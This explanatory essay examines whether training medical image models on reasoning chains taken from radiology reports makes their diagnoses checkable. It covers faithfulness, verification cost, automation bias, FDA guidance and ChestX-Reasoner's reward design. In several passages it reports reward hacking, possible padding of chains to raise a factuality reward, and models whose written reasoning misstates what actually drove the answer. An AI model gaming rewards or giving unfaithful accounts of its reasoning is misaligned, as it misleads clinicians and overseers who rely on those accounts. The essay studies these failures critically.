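# Training medical AI on staged reasoning from expert reports, and whether it makes answers easier to check

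## Chains of reasoning, expert reports and what it means to check an answer

A medical vision-language model takes an image and a question about it, such as a chest X-ray and a request for a diagnosis, and produces text. The simplest kind produces only the answer. Developers now also train such models to write out their reasoning steps first, which together are called a chain of thought, or chain for short. Some developers take the steps from reports that radiologists, pathologists and other experts wrote as part of their routine work. The developers hope that a clinician can then check the steps instead of taking the answer on trust.

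Sim and Chen argue in *Critique of impure reason* (2025), a review of medical language models, that when a model's diagnosis differs from a doctor's, the model's stated reasons help the doctor see where their reasoning diverges. Most evaluations measure only accuracy, and they found remarkably few studies of how these models reach their conclusions.

### How a written step can influence an answer

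A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes how the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program appends it to the text, which becomes the input for the next cycle. So if a model has already written "the costophrenic angles are blunted", those words are part of its input when it computes the score for "effusion". A reasoning step can influence the answer only if the model writes it before the answer. Boman notes that such a step may still be false, and that later computation may ignore it.

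Theory also gives a reason to expect written steps to help. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence for each token. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer can exceed this limit by generating intermediate tokens. With T of them, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided that the size of the vectors it uses to represent tokens grows with the logarithm of the input length. They then trained small transformers on tasks that seem to need many sequential operations, such as composing permutations. Shallow models solved these tasks only when they used a chain of thought, and they still needed a small minimum number of layers.

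The theorem is about extra computation, though, which doesn't require the words to mean what they appear to mean. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that transformers with suitable training did better on certain problems when they had a row of filler dots in place of reasoning steps. The dots allowed more computation but gave a reader no information about it. A fluent chain of reasoning could be serving the same purpose, and a reader couldn't tell from the text alone.

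### From prompting to training

According to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), researchers had already tried having models write out intermediate computations, called "scratchpads", mainly for tasks involving programs. The phrase "chain of thought" caught on with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer, and the model continued in the same style on a new question. The method involved no training. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The reasoning before the answer states that two cans hold six balls and that five and six make eleven.

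Eight such examples more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of school word problems. Only models of roughly 100 billion parameters improved, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains that lowered their scores. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, scores barely improved or fell.

Two of Wei and colleagues' control experiments bear directly on medicine. When the model gave its reasoning after the answer, it performed about as well as with no chain, so the order mattered. Replacing the reasoning with dots also removed the gain. This appears to conflict with the filler-dot result above, but the models in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* had been trained on dots, and the models Wei and colleagues tested had not. They also read 50 chains that had led to correct answers and found 48 of them sound. They called the chain an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour,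 but said that how to fully explain the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

These results don't show whether a chain of reasoning should help with a chest X-ray. Reading an X-ray seems more like perception followed by a short inference than like a long calculation, and prompting helped least with short inferences.

Prompting leaves the model as it was. Chain-of-thought supervision changes it, and the usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning: engineers take a model that already handles general language, feed it worked examples, and adjust its parameters so that it assigns those examples a higher probability. For one example with image $x$, question $q$ and target tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ (the chain followed by the answer), they minimise

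$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next token of the example given the image, the question and all the earlier tokens. *ChestX-Reasoner* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss, averaged over examples, to train a model that reads chest X-rays.

The loss trains the model to imitate the reference text. It weights every token equally, so in an example with sixty tokens of chain and six of answer, the chain supplies ten elevenths of the terms. The "no" in "no pneumothorax" counts as much as a comma. The loss has no term that measures whether the answer depends on the chain.

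The second stage, which some developers use alone, is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own attempts and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took this to an extreme by skipping human-written chains altogether for an early version of its model. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for the required layout. For each question the algorithm drew sixteen attempts and compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the group:

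$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose all sixteen attempts have the right layout and four have the right answer. Each of those four gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the other twelve gets about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including any faulty step before a correct answer.

On a hard school mathematics competition, this version's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its chains were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese midway. DeepSeek-AI made the next version's chains more readable by fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples and adding a reward for keeping to one language, though the language reward slightly lowered performance. Learning to answer correctly did not by itself make the chains readable, which matters if busy doctors are supposed to read them.

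An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores the intermediate steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formalizes the difference by writing $r_h$ for the reward that step $h$ deserves. The learner sees every $r_h$ under process supervision but only their sum under outcome supervision. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues note in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) that outcome rewards still dominate. Their weakness is that they give full credit to a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

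The best-known comparison of training on reasoning steps with training on final answers is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had people label steps in model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and gathered 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained one scoring model on the step labels and another on final answers alone. The step-trained model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. On recent science and mathematics exams, each model picked the solution it scored highest from 100 candidates per question. The step-trained model's choice was right 72.9% of the time, and the answer-trained model's 63.8%. An earlier comparison on easier, grade-school problems had found that the two kinds of training led to about the same final performance.

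DeepSeek-AI nevertheless chose not to use learned scorers of either kind for its reasoning tasks. It reported that they are prone to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, meaning that the model learns to write whatever scores well, whether or not it is good. This is compatible with the result from Lightman and colleagues, who used their scorer only to choose among finished solutions and never trained the solution-writing model against it.

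*FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether process supervision carries over to medicine, because medical errors are often more ambiguous than mathematical ones. Process supervision is also expensive. A program can check a mathematical answer, but people have to judge the steps, and for a chest X-ray those people would be doctors. Fan and colleagues get round this by using the radiologists' reports that hospitals already keep with each X-ray. Their process reward is the share of observations in a chain of reasoning that match the report.

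### What a radiology report contains

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, suggests a format for imaging reports. The report opens with the patient's details, the referring doctor's name and the relevant clinical information. The body describes the procedure and then the findings, in anatomical, pathological and radiological terms. It also covers the examination's limitations, the answer to any specific clinical question, and comparison with earlier studies. The impression comes last and should contain a specific diagnosis when possible, alternatives when appropriate, and any further tests that would help.

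Radiologists write their reports mainly for the doctor who ordered the scan. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) describes the report as the final product of a consultation between colleagues. Patients increasingly read reports too, and the American College of Radiology recommends giving them easy access.

*Decoding collaboration obstacles* (Gunzer, Brandi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 59 neurologists, neurosurgeons and ear, nose and throat specialists at one specialist centre. About 59% said they usually read the entire radiology report, while 39% said they usually read only the impression and so skip the findings, the part that resembles a chain of reasoning. Nearly all said they always or usually look at the images themselves, so they could in principle compare a written step with the image. These numbers are rough because they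 are self-reported and only about 30% of the neurologists and neurosurgeons replied.

Fan and colleagues regard reports as documentation of a radiologist's step-by-step reasoning, from findings to impression. This may overstate what reports record. The College's parameter calls for documentation of results, and the order of findings and impression is a convention that helps the reader. An experienced radiologist may recognise a condition at a glance and then write down the findings that support it, and the report would look the same as if the radiologist had reasoned from the findings.

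Reports also have gaps. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of six sets of professional guidelines, found that only three recommend reporting normal findings. If a radiologist doesn't mention the pleura (the lining around the lungs), they may have found it normal, thought it irrelevant or failed to look. Anyone who builds a chain of reasoning from the report has to decide which.

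### One invented patient

The following report is invented, and so is the patient.

> Findings: Enlarged heart. Blunted costophrenic angles. Increased interstitial markings. No pneumothorax.
>
> Impression: Pulmonary oedema with small pleural effusions.

The costophrenic angles are the sharp corners at the bottom of each lung, where the diaphragm meets the chest wall. Fluid around the lungs (a pleural effusion) collects there and rounds them off. Interstitial markings are the fine lines of the lung's supporting tissue, which thicken when fluid seeps into them (pulmonary oedema). A common cause is a failing heart, which is often enlarged. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall.

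A staged chain divides the same content into fixed stages in a clinical order:

> **Locate:** The structures to examine are the heart, both costophrenic angles, the lung interstitium and the pleural space. **Describe:** The heart is enlarged, the angles are blunted, the interstitial markings are increased, and there is no air in the pleural space. **Grade:** The effusions are small, and the oedema is not graded. **Diagnose:** The blunted angles suggest pleural fluid, and the enlarged heart and increased markings together suggest pulmonary oedema. **Answer:** Pulmonary oedema with small pleural effusions.

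Most of this chain comes from the radiologist, but the radiologist never wrote that the heart and the markings together suggest oedema. Whoever assembled the chain, usually a language model, added that link from general medical knowledge. The word "small" came from the impression, so the steps already contain part of the conclusion they are supposed to lead to. The grading stage had no grade for the oedema, and a less careful assembler might have added "mild". The chain is still report-derived. A synthetic chain is one that a language model composes without an expert's statements to draw on, and an expert-written chain is one that clinicians write or dictate for training.

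### True chains and faithful chains

Suppose a trained model receives this patient's film and produces exactly that chain and that answer. We can judge how good the chain is in several ways, and they can give different results.

Factuality is whether each step is true of the patient or the image, such as whether the heart is actually enlarged. Researchers rarely check the steps against the patient, however. Fan and colleagues compute factuality as the share of the chain's observations that match the radiologist's report, and they count normal findings that the report doesn't mention as correct. If the model reported a real abnormality that the radiologist had missed, this measure would count it as a mistake.

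Faithfulness concerns the model rather than the patient. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they want researchers to treat it as a matter of degree. Plausibility, in their terms, is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing even if the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

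A chain of reasoning can be true but unfaithful. Suppose the hospital that supplied the training films X-rayed its sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that prints "PORTABLE" in the corner of the film. Many of those patients had oedema, and the model has learned to answer "oedema" whenever the word appears. The invented patient's film also has the word on it. The model lists the four findings correctly and gives the correct diagnosis, but it based the diagnosis on the word. If the word were erased, the answer would change, even though the heart and lungs would look the same. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) says more generally that an objectively correct explanation is still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way.

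A chain can also be faithful, meaning it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and still be wrong about the patient. A second model, given the same film, mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung. It writes "a thin line parallel to the chest wall marks the edge of the lung" and answers "pneumothorax". The chain is faithful because this misreading did produce the answer.

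Both chains would read well to a doctor who hadn't seen the film, so both are plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. On this view, expert ratings of a chain measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a component trained on human explanations to justify a model's decisions is not guaranteed to be faithful. Fine-tuning on chains derived from reports is uncomfortably close to that, although the chain comes before the answer and so could affect it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes language models' general tendency towards plausible explanations to how developers train them.

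Nobody can directly observe how the model reaches its answer, so researchers rely on proxies, such as altering the chain of reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, their results can vary across tasks and models, and there is no settled way to validate them.

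Grounding is the link between a step and whatever supports it, such as a region of the image or an entry in the patient's record. The step "blunted costophrenic angles" is grounded if the model outlines each angle on the image. Without the outlines, the doctor has to find the angles. A grounded step can still be false, as it would be if the second model drew a box round its skin fold, but the box would show the doctor where the error is.

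Checkability is how well and how quickly a clinician can tell from the output whether the answer is right. It depends on the reader as well as the text, and an output can be checkable without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. So if doctors do better when they see a chain of reasoning, that is evidence that the chain is useful to them, but not that it is faithful.

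Some steps within a chain are also easier to check than others. The doctor can check the blunted angles, or the second model's supposed pneumothorax, by looking at one part of the film. "Increased interstitial markings" is harder to check because it describes a texture across both lungs, with no sharp line between normal and increased. The doctor more or less has to read the film again, so the chain saves very little time.

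## The argument that written steps make an answer checkable

The hope that clinicians can check a model's answer by reading its reasoning rests on four premises:

1. An expert's report records the reasoning that led to the diagnosis.
2. A model trained to reproduce that reasoning comes to reason in the same way.
3. The steps the model writes determine its answer.
4. A clinician can check the steps more cheaply, or more reliably, than they can work through the case again.

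Premises 1 to 3 are about whether the chain faithfully describes expert-like reasoning, while premise 4 is about the clinician and could be true even if the others were false. Sim and Chen expect visible reasoning to make clinicians trust medical models more, and so use them more. That would be welcome only if premise 4 holds, because otherwise clinicians would be trusting answers they still had no good way to check.

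### Whether a report records the reasoning

Sim and Chen separate the outcome of reasoning from what they call reasoning behaviour, the flow of logic that leads to the outcome. A radiology report contains the outcome but much less of the logic. One type of reasoning they describe is abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. Their example is a patient with raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea, who may have an aneurysm or a stroke. Calling an explanation the most likely implies a comparison with others, but a report may name only the one chosen.

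In the invented report, the radiologist chose pulmonary oedema. Infection and scarring can also increase the interstitial markings, and the radiologist may have considered both. Perhaps the referral mentioned known heart failure and swollen ankles, and the radiologist chose oedema for that reason. A chain assembled from the findings and the impression would leave out the alternatives and the referral, and present the enlarged heart and the markings as if they had been enough.

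These omissions make sense in a short message to a colleague who mostly wants to know what is wrong. The diagnosis also partly determines which findings the report contains. A radiologist who has already decided on oedema may mention the blunted angles and skip a faint, unrelated scar.

Asking radiologists to spell out the rest would help only up to a point. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on how well people can report their own reasoning. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations for their decisions, unaware of what drove them. Split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres can no longer communicate normally, do something similar. When one hemisphere starts an action, the other, which controls language, explains it without access to the real cause.

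*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites Daniel Kahneman's view that people often solve a problem by fast intuition and then justify the answer with slower, deliberate reasoning. This isn't evidence about radiologists in particular, but if they often recognise a disease at a glance, even the reasoning steps an expert writes are partly reconstructed afterwards.

So premise 1 is doubtful as a claim about what the radiologist was thinking, though this may matter less than it seems. Readers can check every line of a published mathematical proof, even though it rarely records how the mathematician found it. A radiology report gives readers less to check than a proof does. A radiologist who writes "blunted costophrenic angles" often gives no measurement or arrow, because the report is meant to inform a colleague who won't audit the reading.

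### Whether the model uses the steps it learns to write

If $c$ is the chain and $a$ the answer, the probability that supervised fine-tuning raises splits into two factors:

$$\pi_\theta(c, a \mid x, q) = \pi_\theta(c \mid x, q)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid x, q, c).$$

The factor $\pi_\theta(c \mid x, q)$ rewards the model for writing the reference chain. The factor $\pi_\theta(a \mid x, q, c)$ rewards it for giving the reference answer, given both the image and the chain. The model can get that answer by reading it off the chain, by recognising the disease in the image, or by some mixture of the two. The chain and the answer came from the same report, so they nearly always agree in the training examples, and the loss doesn't distinguish between these strategies. The model gets almost no practice with cases where the chain and the image support different answers.

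The same problem arises within the written steps. A model could recognise oedema first and then write the findings that usually accompany it in reports. For a typical patient, it would write much the same text as a model that had looked for each finding in turn. The two might differ for a patient with oedema and a heart of normal size, where the first model might still write "enlarged heart".

There is some reason to expect the answer to depend on the chain. Copying a word from earlier text is easier than interpreting an X-ray, so once the chain contains "suggest pulmonary oedema", the model can answer by repeating the diagnosis. Premise 3 may well be true of that last step, but this dependence is nearly trivial. The clinician needs the diagnosis to depend on the described findings, and those findings to depend on the image.

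Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should assume any of this without testing it. They set four conditions for a chain to count as a faithful explanation. Each step must be causally relevant, so that replacing "the heart is enlarged" with "the heart is not enlarged" could change the answer. The answer must depend on the written steps, not on something else, such as the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the film. The chain must be complete, in that it discloses every important cause, though it needn't describe every internal operation. The reasoning must also be sound. This last condition is an odd fit, because they call all four jointly necessary but concede that a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning faithfully.

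Their explanation for why chains fail these conditions begins with the transformer, which processes many things in parallel, whereas a written account is a single sequence. They cite a study that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a remembered pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60 with other features that did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. Models also have redundant routes to the same answer, so another route can take over if one fails, and a written step may describe a route that made no difference.

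Stechly and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that models trained on random or corrupted intermediate steps could perform about as well as models trained on correct ones. This matters for premise 2 because a medical model that becomes more accurate after training on report-derived chains hasn't necessarily learned to reason from findings to diagnosis. Attempts to train for faithfulness have partly succeeded, but on complex problems models often go back to plausible explanations that don't reflect what caused their answers.

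The point about parallel processing shows that a chain leaves things out, but not that the written steps have no effect on the answer, since every step becomes input to what follows. Much of the evidence also comes from smaller models, as the paper acknowledges. The paper gives weight to the reply that on hard problems a model can't reach the answer without writing intermediate steps, in which case the chain is part of the computation. It responds that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

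But this reply is not very reassuring for chest X-rays, because models can already answer many questions about them without writing any steps. The steps are often unnecessary for the answer, though a model might still use them when it writes them. Whether it does has to be tested.

One might also object that this standard is stricter than the one we apply to radiologists, whose introspection is unreliable too. Barez and colleagues reply that people can cross-examine a human expert using documents and credentials, and that training can teach a model to separate what it computes from what it writes, which people don't normally learn to do. Researchers can also inspect a model's internals in ways that would be illegal and immoral with people.

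Medical researchers seem especially likely to assume that a chain of thought shows a model's actual reasoning. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers whose abstracts mention chains of thought and used the language model GPT-4o to classify what each paper claimed about them. In 217 papers, the method or a safety argument relied on that assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 (40%) relied on it, though that is a small sample.

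### When checking is cheaper than reading the film again

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person make a better decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. In their example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze, and a person must decide whether to believe it. With no explanation, they have to solve the maze themselves, trust the program blindly or ignore it. If the program draws the path, they can trace it quickly, and they need to solve only the mazes where the path runs through a wall. Computer scientists study other problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

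They then tabulated 29 results from earlier studies to find cases where a person with an AI's advice did better than either the person or the AI alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of the results, and all five showed this improvement. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such improvement. The remaining three did, but people did equally well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

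The split is very clean, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld made the judgement about verification themselves, after the results were published. Only one of the 29 results was about treating patients. It came from a study of sepsis in which the explanation ranked the inputs by importance, and it was a failure. The table suggests that putting reasoning into prose doesn't determine whether an explanation succeeds. Seven of the results involved written rationales, and four of those were successes, all on question-answering tasks such as trivia.

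Checking a diagnosis often requires comparing it with the alternatives, unlike checking that a path leads out of a maze. Fok and Weld give a closer example, a maze with three exits where the person must say which is nearest. They conjecture that seeing a path to one exit would help very little, while seeing the shortest paths to all three would settle the matter. Similarly, a chain of reasoning may describe the heart, the angles and the markings on an X-ray correctly, and the patient may still have an infection. To check the diagnosis, the clinician would also need to see how well the film fits infection and scarring, and training a model on reports that name one diagnosis does little to teach it to write out that comparison.

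Absent or missed findings are also hard to check. A box on the film can show the clinician where a blunted angle is but can't show that there is no pneumothorax, and the chain won't mention a nodule the model has missed. To rule out a pneumothorax or a missed nodule, the clinician has to search the whole film.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the savings disappear. Suppose that reading a film unaided takes time $T$ and checking a chain takes time $k$. The clinician rejects a fraction $r$ of the chains and reads those films from scratch. The average time per film is $k + rT$, so checking saves time only if

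$$k < (1 - r)\,T.$$

If a reading takes two minutes, a check takes 90 seconds, and the clinician rejects one chain in five and then does a full reading, the average is 114 seconds, which saves six seconds per film. If the check includes a search of the whole film, the checking time $k$ is about as large as the reading time $T$, and there is no saving. In that case the chain seems more likely to improve reliability than to save time, since it might draw attention to an angle that the clinician would have missed.

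The benefit also depends on how much the reader knows. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into how groups reach agreement, which found that one member can demonstrate a correct answer to the others only if they know enough to recognise it. A radiologist can judge whether interstitial markings are increased, but a junior doctor on a night shift, who probably needs the help more, may not be able to.

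These obstacles have little to do with faithfulness. If the model that bases its diagnosis on the word "PORTABLE" outlines the blunted angles on the film, the clinician can see that they are blunted, whatever led the model to its answer. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that instead copies a diagnosis from similar training examples and explains it with textbook medicine. They grant that the explanation could help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but they worry about over-trust and hidden systematic errors.

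An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached its answer and still give a clinician little help in checking it. For example, the explanation might be that the texture of the lower lungs resembles that of thousands of films labelled "oedema", and the clinician could do almost nothing with this. Fok and Weld give the example of a large linear model that displays all its numerical weights, which are a perfectly faithful account of how it works but useless for checking an answer.

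Unfaithfulness still makes the model's errors harder to catch. Suppose the next film also has "PORTABLE" on it but the patient's lungs are clear. The model answers "oedema" and writes findings to match. The clinician would probably catch a false statement about the angles but could easily miss one about "increased interstitial markings". A faithful chain would have mentioned the word on the film, and the clinician would have known at once to disregard the answer. Fok and Weld limit their claim to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations help people learn over time what a model can do. A clinician who uses the same model on a thousand films needs to learn this.

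### Whether clinicians will do the checking

Premise 4 requires only that a clinician can check the steps, but patients benefit only if the clinician does. Researchers who study how people work with machines had mostly held that automation bias occurs when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 papers, six of them from health care, and found the bias in single tasks too, typically diagnostic ones in which the machine's output was hard to verify. The evidence is patchy, since few of the papers reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

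Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, define verification complexity as the number of steps a person needs to check an output, where a step means acquiring, transforming, interpreting or using information. The review used this definition. With a box on the film, checking a blunted angle takes perhaps two steps, looking and judging, while the interstitial markings take several more. Every further statement in a chain adds steps. Checkability therefore conflicts somewhat with completeness, because a chain that disclosed every important cause would be longer and take more work to check.

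People may skip a check even when it is easy. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs for nine invented patients each. Every case contained one real prescribing error. The software gave correct alerts in some cases, gave incorrect alerts in others and did no checking in the rest. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check against a drug reference built into the system.

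Without alerts, the students missed the real error in 49% of cases. When the software was supposed to be checking but failed to flag the error, they missed it in 78%. When it wrongly flagged a safe drug, they left that drug out 64% of the time, compared with 7% without alerts.

Lyell and colleagues varied how much information each case contained and found that more complicated cases made no difference to the bias. This seems to count against the idea of verification complexity, but looking up one wrongly flagged drug probably took about the same effort in simple and complicated cases.

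Compared with a bare alert, a chain of reasoning might make clinicians either more careful or less careful. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) reports that users who disagreed with a model thought about the decision for longer when they had an explanation, but it also cites work suggesting that explanations can give a false impression of rigour and make people less vigilant.

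Hondrich and Ruschemeier argue that verification depends on the system, the user and the setting, and that the weakest of the three limits how much can be verified. If they are right, a well-grounded chain of reasoning will do little for an exhausted doctor with forty films to read. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026), automation bias is especially strong under time pressure and in ambiguous or rare cases, which are also the cases where doctors most want help.

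### The US test of independent review

American law contains a version of premise 4. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the law in non-binding guidance, revised in January 2026, which sets out the products it means to regulate.

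A model that reads X-rays can't qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its answers. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet. The first excludes any software meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, including X-rays, scans and pathology slides. One of the agency's examples of a device is software that gives a prioritised list of possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image.

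The FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that drafts a summary, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, from a radiologist's findings. This applies only if the recommendation follows clinical guidelines, a professional reviews and finalises the draft, and the software meets the other criteria. If the same software produces the findings from the image, it is a device. For the invented patient, the line would fall between "Describe" and "Diagnose". A program could go from "enlarged heart" and "increased interstitial markings" to "pulmonary oedema" without being regulated as a device, but not if it also determined from the film whether the heart was enlarged.

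The FDA recommends that developers provide much more than a list of reasoning steps to satisfy the condition on independent review. They should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing inputs. The agency also wants developers to avoid overloading the reader, and says some may need to run usability tests.

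One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the patient's record. It fails because the doctor can't tell which information the software used, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A chain could help identify those variables, but only if it were faithful, since it could also list plausible variables that had no influence. A chain about a single patient couldn't supply the validation data.

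The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation, and automation bias increases under pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency previously discussed this limit under a different criterion and still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. But software that uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre clearly remains a device, even though it doesn't analyse the image.

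## Models trained on reasoning taken from clinical reports

Developers of medical reasoning models first borrowed their methods from general-purpose models. HuatuoGPT-o1, a text-only medical model from 2024, learned from reasoning generated by a language model, which attempted questions, compared its answers with the known ones and tried again when it was wrong. MedVLM-R1 and Med-R1, which answer questions about medical images, followed in early 2025. Their developers used reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, much as DeepSeek-AI had. Fan and colleagues object that this approach ignores the reasoning already present in hospital reports, so they built ChestX-Reasoner to use that reasoning.

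### How a report becomes a chain

Fan and colleagues turned three public collections of chest X-rays and their reports into questions of five types. The model has to determine whether a given disease is present, choose a disease from four options, choose a combination of findings from four options, list every abnormality without any options, or compare two X-rays and decide whether a condition has improved, worsened or stayed the same.

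GPT-4o then builds the chain in three steps. Suppose the question is whether the invented patient's film shows pulmonary oedema, and the answer is yes. GPT-4o first uses the question, answer and report to draft a plan of what to examine. The plan might cover heart size, the interstitial markings, the costophrenic angles, pleural fluid and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia).

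Next, GPT-4o searches the report for evidence on each item. The invented report covers the first four but doesn't mention consolidation, so GPT-4o records that there is no consolidation. Fan and colleagues justify this by assuming that physicians do not miss abnormal findings in their reports. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites the plan and the evidence as a paragraph that ends with the answer.

This produced 59,000 training examples with chains, averaging about five steps each, and another 1,000 for testing. A further 1.2 million training examples have only a question and an answer.

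GPT-4o also checked the chains against the reports. On average, 82% of a chain's observations matched, compared with about 60% for chains that GPT-4o and another general model wrote in the ordinary way. Nearly one observation in five failed to match even though the model that wrote the chains had been given the report, yet Fan and colleagues present the result as a success. They discarded every chain with a mismatch. The training chains had only this automatic check, but radiologists also rated the test chains against the films and reports. On a scale from −10 to 10, the average scores for factuality, completeness and validity were between 7.2 and 8.0.

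### Scoring a chain against the report

To score the chains that a trained model writes, Fan and colleagues devised a measure called RadRScore. GPT-4o extracts a list of observations $M$ from the model's chain, and compares it with the observations $R$ in the radiologist's report and $G$ in the reference chain built from that report. RadRScore is the mean of three fractions:

$$\text{factuality}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M|},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad \text{effectiveness}=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|M|}.$$

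Suppose a model writes that the invented patient has an enlarged heart, blunted angles, no pneumothorax and a nodule in the right lung. Three of these four observations are in the report, so factuality is 0.75. The reference chain has the five observations from the oedema example, and the model stated two of them, the heart and the angles, so completeness is 2/5, or 0.40, and effectiveness is 2/4, or 0.50. The mean of the three scores is 0.55.

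Replacing the mention of the nodule with "the ribs are normal" would have raised factuality to 1.00 and the mean to 0.63, because unmentioned normal findings count as factual.

### Training ChestX-Reasoner

Fan and colleagues started with Qwen2VL-7B, a general vision-language model with seven billion parameters. In the first stage, they fine-tuned it on examples with and without reasoning chains. They prompted it either to reason or to answer directly, so a user can switch the chain off to save time.

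The second stage was reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each question. For a multiple-choice question that came with a report, the reward was

$$r = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{factuality}},$$

where each term is at most 1. The last term is the process reward, and it is the factuality fraction from RadRScore. An attempt in the right format with a correct answer and an entirely false chain earns 2, and so does one with a wrong answer and an entirely true chain. Examples without a report have only the first two terms.

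The reward leaves out completeness and effectiveness, so the model can score higher in training by padding its chain with safe statements, which would also give a doctor more to read. Suppose the model adds four statements about normal structures to the chain with the nodule, none of them mentioned in the report or the reference chain. Factuality rises from 0.75 to 0.875 because seven of the eight observations now count as correct, but effectiveness falls to 0.25 and the overall RadRScore falls from 0.55 to 0.51. Fan and colleagues don't report whether the model padded its chains this way.

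### What the training achieved

ChestX-Reasoner's average RadRScore was 0.531, compared with 0.349 for the starting model and 0.472 for GPT-4o. ChestX-Reasoner probably scored higher partly because it had trained on tens of thousands of reasoning chains built in the same way as the reference chains.

The separate fractions give less reason to rely on the steps. Factuality ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 across the five types of question, and completeness from 0.24 to 0.52. Even with the generous treatment of normal findings, 22% to 41% of observations disagreed with the report. At a factuality of 0.7, a chain of five observations would fully match the report about one time in six if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult films, which would make fully correct chains more common.

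ChestX-Reasoner correctly answered 80.0% of the yes-or-no questions, 68.8% of those about a single disease and 78.5% of those about combinations. GPT-4o scored 62.0%, 49.8% and 49.2%, respectively. On questions about change over time, ChestX-Reasoner scored 66.1%, with a wide confidence interval of 54% to 78%.

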